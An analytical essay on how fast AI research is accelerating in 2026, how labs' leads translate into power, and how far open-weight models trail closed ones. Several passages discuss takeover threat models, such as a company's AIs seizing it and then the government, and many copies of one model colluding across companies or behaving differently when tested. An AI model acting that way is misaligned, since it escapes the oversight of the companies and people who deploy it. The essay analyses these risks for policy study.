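Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes software progress 2.5 to 3 times faster than before, because growth in training compute has not sped up. Growth figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* give a similar result. Training compute was growing about 4.5x a year, while better training algorithms and later enhancements contributed about 3x each, for a total of about 40x. Two years of progress in one would be 1,600x. If compute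 still supplies only 4.5x, software has to supply about 360x instead of 9x, which is 2.7 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in the square-root example above, so labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in software. A cautious range of 2–3x for the software speedup therefore requires 4–9x as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10x as much labor, with a wide margin either way, and it depends heavily on the equal weights. If labor counted for 70% of research effort, about 4x as much would be enough to speed up software 2.7x.

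Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Controlled experiments are also hard to run. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. They consider data from their follow-up experiment unreliable, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI and some run several agents at once. Neither the 10x nor the 12x estimate is reliable enough to confirm the other.

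### Helping researchers and replacing them

According to GovAI's paper, Anthropic reported as of August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

The rise from 1% to 26% is large, but 26% is still low enough to limit the overall speedup. By Amdahl's law, a job runs only 1.35 times faster if 26% of it takes no time. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with the other 74%, where people still direct the work closely.

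METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI can still speed up a lab a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the problems and judge the answers.

In the model, R already rises with A, but the loop has not closed. The value of λ/β matters most once AI can also choose which ideas to try.

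### From better models to actual use

The public sees only the second rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from evaluations of released models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But released models are a poor guide to what is happening inside a laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x when the recent unreleased models were included, and a single jump no longer explained the data.

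Speeding up one step of the work doesn't guarantee faster results, even inside a laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's figure for the pace of progress is only about 2x. According to Brinsa, such a gap can arise because an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

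Revenue gives a rough measure of adoption. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and about 8x, annualized, in the part of 2026 he covered. Revenue went from doubling about 1.7 times a year in 2024 to about three times a year in 2026, so by this measure adoption sped up by a factor of about 1.8. But most of the rise came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its pace. High revenue growth also doesn't show that customers have reorganized their work around the AI they are buying.

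*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages, each with its own timetable. The surveyed researchers made the same distinction when they put the full automation of labor 69 years after machines that outperform people at every task. Their forecasts are not stable, though, because between two surveys the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier while the date for capability moved only 13.

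RAND concludes that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while workforce policy can respond to observed effects on the labor market. A government that waited for job losses before acting on AI-enabled cyberattacks would be tracking labor-market change when it should be tracking AI capabilities.

Institutions can be slower still. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when technology speeds up, everything that doesn't speed up with it in effect slows down. They imagine people living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a real example from the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. A key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Kapoor,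 Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

Slow institutions can give people time to adapt, but only if AI's effects have to pass through those institutions. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research doesn't need approval from regulators or consent from customers.

### Physical limits

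Physical production is the hardest rate to speed up. Geohot, whose company ships a device about as complex as a phone, describes suppliers sending the wrong part, chips warping in the oven, and shipments from China taking three weeks by boat. Faster thinking would remove few of these delays because most have other causes.

In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best experiment needed 9.4 units of time to finish its search when tests were fast, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Luuk notes that a large advantage over other researchers need not mean rapid progress. Required approvals also cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6x to 2.8x in the digital case, because the more intelligent agent wasted less time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting.

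The model assumes that a test takes equally long whoever runs it. But a better researcher might find a quicker test, run many tests at once or replace some with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics or drug development. AI research lies in between, because it is digital but a full training run can be as slow and expensive as a physical experiment.

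On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress at the old pace would those fields make in one calendar year? On a classic fast-takeoff view, this number stays low for months while AI improves itself in software, and then centuries of progress arrive almost at once. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself quickly until machines also automate chipmaking and the rest of the AI supply chain, so physical signs appear earlier. Many skeptics expect AI to speed these fields up modestly or not at all.

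A government that watched only factories and power plants would therefore get some warning if the slow view is right, but almost none if the fast view is right. Training compute at Anthropic has not grown faster than before, according to METR, so the first rate has already sped up without a visible contribution from physical production.

### The skeptical case and the replies

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that one is not imminent. He wrote six weeks before METR published its assessment, and the public evidence at the time gave good reason for doubt. Mowshowitz concedes that released models alone could still support the view that the rate had not changed. Well-informed people on the other side also expected only a small speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

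Skeptics can accept METR's 2x speedup and still doubt an explosion. Progress in the best released models sped up by almost as much in 2024, when laboratories found a productive new method, and no runaway growth followed. A doubling could again be a one-time increase, after which progress continues at a steady, faster rate. The feedback model predicts this if λ/β is below 1 or if experiments are the bottleneck.

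The main evidence against a single jump is METR's data on newer, unreleased models, which Brinsa reports made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Cotra adds that as easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more just to maintain a doubled pace, so a year at 2x would itself be a sign that AI's help is increasing. This argument is good if AI caused most of the acceleration from the start, but weaker if hiring or a new method did, which METR thinks is possible for late 2025.

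In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking early in the year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, Patel expected it by 2030. The argument depends on how much AI research resembles those fields. It resembles them in that a laboratory can try a new training method and see whether the model improves, but this test is much more expensive than checking a proof.

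Smith, who published Naam's essay, has since come to doubt that the discussion should center on an intelligence explosion (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). That doubt is reasonable for some risks, since a released model that helps people attack computer networks is dangerous at any growth rate. But for plans that depend on having time to react, it matters a great deal whether progress in the laboratories stays at 2x or is on its way to 10x.

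### Test case 1 in late 2026

In the first test case, a few laboratories speed up research many times over while the rest of the world adopts the results slowly. Late 2026 partly fits this case. Research at Anthropic has probably sped up, while the company's training compute and the world economy have kept growing at their earlier rates.

The size of the speedup doesn't fit, because 2x is not "many times over". METR has also measured the 2x speedup at only one company, and its 1.4x figure for all developers gives some reason to doubt that every laboratory has matched it. Adoption doesn't fit either. Judged by revenue, the use of AI sped up about as much as Anthropic's research did, from a very small base. The slow part is probably less the buying of AI than the reviewing, approving and reorganizing that a firm does afterward.

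The mismatch gets worse as research speeds up. Suppose firms and governments can absorb one year of progress, measured at the old pace, each calendar year. If laboratories work at 2x the old pace, the backlog grows by one year of progress annually, and governments could reduce it with quicker approvals and more staff. At 10x, it grows by nine years annually, and no ordinary reform would keep up. Laboratories probably can't go from 2x to 10x while people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results.

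## When a lead in AI turns into concentrated power

Faster research also changes how much a small lead matters, but speed favors a single winner only if the takeoff is short compared with the lead. The usual expectation that a fast takeoff produces one winner depends on the leader finishing before anyone else has properly started. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart. The leader would finish a week-long takeoff before its rival started, but it would be only a twelfth of the way through a three-year takeoff when its rival started.

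Finishing first doesn't automatically bring power. A lead in time has to become a lead in capability, the capability has to produce economic or military means, and someone has to be willing to use them. Any of these steps can fail, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a laboratory will make as much progress in three months as it used to make in thirty. A leader that stays three months ahead while everyone speeds up could therefore end up ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

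Whether a laboratory with a three-month lead stays three months ahead depends on why research speeds up. If each laboratory speeds up only when its own models become good enough, the follower still reaches each point three months after the leader, even though the gap in progress grows. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because a new model on the market helps all researchers equally, the gap stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover much faster.

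| Pace of research | Gap if each speeds up through its own work | Time to reach the leader's current level | Gap if both speed up on the same day | Time to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2x | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 10x | 30 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 days |

A lasting difference in pace matters more than the initial lead. If the leader works at twice the old pace and the follower at 1.5 times, the gap grows each year by six months of progress at the old pace. A three-month gap becomes nine months after one year and fifteen after two. The follower would then need ten months to get to where the leader already is. METR's figure for Anthropic is higher than the one for all developers, but Anthropic's slow baseline may explain this, so nobody has shown that a difference in pace exists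 today.

Small differences in research ability may also compound once AI does most of the research. Whether they do depends on the ratio λ/β in the software growth model described earlier. If two laboratories follow the same path three months apart, and their software takes a year to double for the first time, the leader's software is about 20% better at the start. With λ/β at 1.4, it is about 80% better by the tenth doubling, because software then almost doubles in three months. With λ/β at 1, the advantage stays at about 20%, and at 0.6 it shrinks to about 5%.

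This is why some people who expect a runaway loop also expect one winner, whether or not the economy changes first. They think several rivals will remain only if AI research never takes off, for instance because there is too little computing power. One exception would be a group of AIs that agree to delay further self-improvement because they, too, might fail to align their successors. The argument is sound within the model, but the model assumes that each laboratory uses only its own ideas, while real laboratories also use ideas from outside.

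### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff with no sudden jump. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restated the argument and withdrew one of its steps.

Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to dominate everyone else. Naval technology, for example, changed so fast that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and one of them might keep its lead for a few years. In a takeoff, spies would have only a few years to steal from one company, whereas they had decades to steal from whole economies during the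 Industrial Revolution.

By the 30-year benchmark, a three-month lead would be decisive only if progress ran at 120 times the old pace. That figure is rough, because the benchmark covers all of a country's technology, and a year of progress in AI may not be equal to a year of progress in ships, fuel and factories.

Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars (the lead in ideas) grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leading project instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration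 would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years was in the 20th century.

If everything speeds up equally, the lead an actor needs shrinks along with the lead it has, so the speed of the takeoff doesn't affect who dominates. A faster takeoff helps the leader only to the extent that research speeds up more than copying, spying and job changes do. Research probably will speed up more, because people still need time to move between companies and learn unfamiliar methods. Kokotajlo agreed that this difference would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past.

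He also kept a version of the claim that doesn't depend on a long initial lead. He thought it would probably be enough for about 30% of the strategically relevant research to take place inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The 30% is a guess, but it suggests that it's better to watch the share of useful new ideas that one project both produces and keeps than the overall speed of progress.

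### How followers catch up

Christiano argued to Kokotajlo that a project that keeps its technology secret instead of selling it earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind rivals that trade with one another. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a promising project for years before it makes a profit. Developers of closed models avoid much of this trade-off by selling access to their models but not the models themselves. However, customers can collect a model's answers and train cheaper models to imitate them.

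Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, where employers can't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Even a researcher who takes no documents knows which approaches failed and can save a new employer months of experiments.

Theft can close a gap quickly, depending on what the thief takes. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still had to produce the fissile material and build the bomb, and it tested its first one four years after the United States did. Stolen source code can likewise be hard to use without the engineers who wrote it, and a lead of a few months could be over before the thief understands the code. Stolen weights are more immediately useful, but the thief gets only the model as it was when stolen. If the leader now works ten times as fast as before, a copy stolen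 a month ago is behind by what used to be ten months of progress.

Shared suppliers also keep competitors close, because developers with enough money can buy similar chips. Diminishing returns have the same effect, because the leader has to find the next hard idea while its followers can still use easier ones and already know which results are possible.

The leader has its own advantages. Kokotajlo lists its ability to attract talent and investment, its larger supply of user data, and its influence over regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market. Theory alone can't settle which effects are stronger.

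### How close the leading developers are

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), whose index combines many tests into one score, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 almost five points ahead of any other developer's best model. By mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of it on the same index. The table adds results from September, preserved by the newsletter The Code, and from October, when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. Moonshot is the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

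| Month in 2026 | Leader | Gap to the next developer | Gap to Moonshot's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Almost 5 points | No comparison |
| July | Anthropic | 1 point | 3 points |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at 53 | None | 9 points |
| October | Anthropic, at 58 | 1 point | 12 points |

A lead of almost five points therefore fell to one in about five weeks. The gap to Moonshot seems to have grown fourfold between July and October, but part of that growth comes from changes to the index. In July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5. In September, the same two models were six points apart on a revised set of tests. The wider gap may be more accurate, because harder tests can separate models that looked similar on easier ones. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's actual lead grew by that much in two months.

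Models with the same overall score can also differ widely in specific abilities. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied overall, but on a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 33.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%.

Leads on Epoch AI's separate index can be converted into time. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the best score rose from 150.0 to 162.5, or about 1.2 points a month. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June by 0.8 points, which is less than three weeks of progress at that rate. Its margin of error overlaps almost completely with that of the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record in November 2025 by 2.8 points, or a little over two months of progress, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later.

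OpenAI held the record for most of that period, but its lead was never large enough to keep others from taking it. Leads of a few weeks are far too short to be decisive at double the old pace. The real gaps may be larger, though, because neither index covers unreleased models.

### Chips and countries

Chipmaking is more concentrated than model development. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those chips and most competing advanced chips, including the ones Google designs for its own use. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

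Nvidia is not on the way to dominance in the sense used here, because it cannot make its own chips, the US government restricts where it may sell them, and its largest customers are designing alternatives. It can still affect who remains in the race. As long as it sells to everyone, it helps followers keep up. If it had to favor one developer, or if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, developers that had looked like independent rivals would all depend on the chips they already owned. The third test case covers this situation, in which many rivals share the same foundations.

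In October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models between them, according to Artificial Analysis. Both companies are in San Francisco, so the United States is in a strong position whichever of them is ahead. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 points, was closer to Google's best model, at 50, than Google's was to the leader. On this measure, China is therefore behind the United States but within reach of Google, which almost everyone counts as a leading developer.

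These scores don't measure how many chips each country has or how well its government uses AI, and both matter more for national power than a few points on an index. A political decision could also end competition inside the United States. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a merger into one project isn't inevitable, and tentatively concludes that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

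### From capability to power

A better model doesn't immediately give its owner control over much of the economy. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 would have to double more than twelve times to equal world output. Even at the industry's 2026 pace of about three doublings a year, that would take four years. Long before then, a government would probably tax, regulate or nationalize the company.

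Turning a lead in AI into military power takes time, because someone has to build the weapons that an AI designs, and rivals can copy the designs in the meantime. Superior equipment also doesn't guarantee political success. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the serious weapons in the country dated from a war that had ended in 1989. American forces quickly removed the Taliban from power, but the Taliban regained it twenty years later. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since a country that can deliver even a few of them can deter a much more advanced opponent. To overcome that deterrent, the leader in AI would need a reliable way to disable or intercept all of them.

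Supply is another weak point. Critics of Kokotajlo's historical argument illustrated this with a thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 is moved back to 1910. Its army could defeat any opponent of the time, but the factories and refineries of 1910 might not provide enough fuel and steel to keep it moving. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its supplies ran out. An AI developer that was years ahead in software but bought its chips and electricity from others would face a similar problem.

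The best historical evidence on the other side comes from small groups that took over much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's population and wealth, and ruled its center about two years later. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru. But Cortés also had large numbers of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders, so the number of Spanish soldiers is a poor measure of the force involved. The conquest shows that a small group can win by using other people's strength, but not that better technology is enough.

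Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but found this much less plausible for a company. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he imagines a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism strengthened by AI, rather than by fighting it, usually after the company's own AIs have taken over the company. If this is possible, total resources matter less than access to the people who control them, and a country can lose the ability to act independently even while it has the world's strongest army.

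Even an actor with the means may choose not to use them. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An actor may also be unsure whether its advantage is decisive, since it can find out only by trying. Several actors could each have such an advantage at different times and not use it.

Fast progress weakens this restraint. If everyone's research speeds up together and a lead lasts only nine days, the leader has to decide within that time whether to use it, and waiting for more information means giving up the advantage. Rivals who expect this may try to strike first. A short lead can therefore be dangerous even if it is too small to win with. The leader's restraint is also little evidence of how an AI would act if it had taken control of the leading project, because the AI's aims could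 be quite different.

### Whether balances of power last

If no one wins at first, runners-up with AI almost as capable as the leader's could fight back fairly effectively and could also form a coalition, according to Issa Rice's reading of Christiano in *Soft-hard takeoff*. Kokotajlo doubted that forming one would be easy, because a large coalition leaks information to the leader more readily than the leader leaks to it, and because the second to tenth strongest states seldom unite against the strongest.

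People who expect a single winner in the end also argue that rivalry is unlikely to last indefinitely, because hostile powers would have to keep developing stronger AI without any of them ever gaining a decisive lead and using it. If the chance of one doing so were 2% a year, it would reach 64% over 50 years. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, but a stable agreement or a strong defensive technology could lower it.

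Skeptics reply that people who expect a single winner often assume that a balance of power must end, without showing why. Separate states have coexisted since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and many species of plankton compete without one of them taking over the ocean. But although the system of independent states has lasted, most of its original members in the Holy Roman Empire have disappeared. The empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648. Only about seven share its territory now, and nearly all of them belong to the European Union or NATO.

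Around 1950, Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000 there would be a global war, a population collapse or a world government, unless something unforeseen happened. None of these happened. One explanation is that nuclear war came to look unwinnable and nobody developed a reliable defense against missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defenses. If AI made a reliable defense possible, this reason for stability would disappear. American dominance after the Cold War faded within a few decades, so a world with one leading power is not necessarily stable either.

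None of these historical rivals could copy itself or redesign its own mind. If AI research settles at a steady, faster rate, the history of states is a reasonable guide, and several powers may well last. That history is much weaker evidence if small leads compound.

### Many copies of one model

It is harder to count the powers in a balance when the actors are AI agents. For example, a thousand competing companies might employ a million agents, all running on the same model. *AGIs as collectives*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argues that a group of cooperating agents can do more than any one of its members, and that it may be useful to think of the whole group as a single AI. Similarly, each person is intelligent, but chimpanzees have to deal with the combined ability of very many people.

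The million agents can arguably be counted as one actor because they share the same training. A flaw in one agent is probably present in all of them, so an attacker who finds it can use it against every company at once. If the training also gave the agents lasting aims of their own, each copy would have reason to expect help from the others, and the copies could coordinate across companies that believe they are competing.

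The case for counting copies of a model as separate agents is that each has different instructions, information and work to protect. Two copies with identical weights can pursue opposite results if one bargains for a buyer and the other for a seller. Even copies with the same aims may not trust each other, because neither may know whether someone has retrained or deceived the other. Each may therefore prefer to keep resources under its own control. This can leave them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each protects itself and both do worse. Agents with different aims may cooperate well if all of them reliably keep promises.

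The number of actors to count therefore depends on the danger. For prices and wages, there may be a thousand, since each company gives its own orders. For a hidden security flaw, there is effectively one. For an AI takeover, it depends on whether the copies would work together against the companies that use them. Evaluators can partly test this by assigning copies to opposing sides and giving them a chance to collude, although agents that recognize the test may behave differently in real use.

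If the model is closed, its developer also has power over all thousand companies, even if the agents never coordinate, because it can retrain or withdraw the model for all of them at once. If the developer has published the weights, it can no longer do this, and each company can change its own copy, so the agents may become less alike over time.

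## Open models that follow closed and unreleased ones

The same AI abilities tend to pass through several stages of release, though debates about openness often treat publishing a model's weights as a choice between two futures. A laboratory first has a model that only its own staff use. Later it sells access to that model or a similar one. Some months after that, an open-weight model, usually from another company, reaches about the same level.

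In 2026 these stages occurred within seven months. On April 7 Anthropic announced that only selected companies could use the preview of its Mythos model, according to *Release tension* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which anyone could pay to use, followed in June. On November 4 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score than Fable 5.

The developer loses some control at each stage. Its staff work under its own rules. It doesn't know most of its customers, but it can monitor their requests and close their accounts. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model in private, provided they have the hardware. Most households don't, so they wait longer for a model they can run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

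Some models never become open. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of some Qwen models and sells others only as a service.

### What sets the delays

Before a public release, a developer has to test the model, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve its customers, and it can also choose to wait. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months.

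How soon an open-weight model follows depends more on the followers. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error, but a follower can't start distilling until it has access to the closed model.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is especially useful in post-training, when the model learns to reason, use tools and follow instructions. It helps less in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, when the model learns from huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's July model as somewhat distilled, and as closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. One would expect this from a company that trains on other models' answers and is short of chips.

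Published research helps followers too. The Decoder (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models efficiently. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open source requires. Other companies can run and modify these models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

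A shortage of chips slows both training and running a model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights is one way around this, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips. The US government restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned ones.

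Theft could remove most of the delay. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If a closed model is about as large, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in three and a half hours. A training recipe is far smaller, so it is harder to protect. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a US company soon trains an AI that can replace human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights. Using a stolen recipe requires chips and months of training, but the recipe, unlike stolen weights, also helps with later models. A government that stole the recipe or the weights would have little reason to publish them, so theft would probably add another powerful rival without making the model available to everyone.

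When a laboratory delays releasing a finished model, open models appear to follow it more closely. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower publishes an equally good open-weight model in September. The lag between public releases is two months, but the lag from when the first model was finished is eight. If the laboratory had waited until October, the follower would have seemed to be ahead. A shrinking lag between releases can therefore mean that followers are catching up or that leaders are waiting longer to release.

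### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trailed the first public closed model with at least the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, at their releases. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

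Between major open releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model on December 3, and the lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by then. Figures from release days therefore understate the average lag. If a new open model arrives 60 days behind and the next one comes four months later, the lag averages about 120 days in between.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for every day of a period. From January to late May 2026, the lag averaged four months if an open model counts as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. It averaged six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher. The six-month figure fits better with the average difference in scores, which was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The best models were gaining about 1.2 points a month, so that difference is more than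 six months of progress.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. But there was almost no lag on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

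*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind closed ones when the test questions are public, and eight to ten months behind when they are private. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on well-known tests. If so, private tests are a better guide to how the models will do on new problems.

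| Basis of comparison | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release | 64 days | Raschka |
| Overall score, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall score, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
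| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Observers disagree about the size of the gap even for a single model. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3 is 95 days, or just over three months. Interconnects AI's *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and most likely six.

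The history of the lag is equally uncertain. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks finds it smallest around DeepSeek-R1, only a month later. Both can be right, because R1 had learned to reason step by step before answering and V3 had not. Old tests also become less informative once every good model does well on them, so SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each.

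A government worried about hacking should plan around the estimated lag for hacking, which is about twice Raschka's overall estimate. None of these estimates includes unreleased models.

### Filtering hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company.

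Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

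Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the published model solved 81% and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

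Without filtering, the extra training would have raised the model's score by about 57 percentage points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with many targets can move on to the next one after a failure. Such an attacker could also switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

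Kimi K3's weights had been public since July, so another group with enough chips could have given it similar training and left the security material in. Testing an open-weight model as published can therefore understate the risk of releasing it. Testing a version deliberately trained for misuse would be better, although nobody can try every kind of further training.

Moonshot also argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If so, defenders had at least that long to look for flaws with a stronger model. The company adds that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. These are good arguments for letting hacking ability spread gradually, but they depend on defenders having used those months to look for flaws.

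### The gap to unreleased models

Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the gap between the models laboratories use internally and the ones they sell will widen by default. Even a constant delay before release would cover more progress as research speeds up. Patel also expects the delay to grow, because releasing a model will have more drawbacks and smaller benefits for laboratories.

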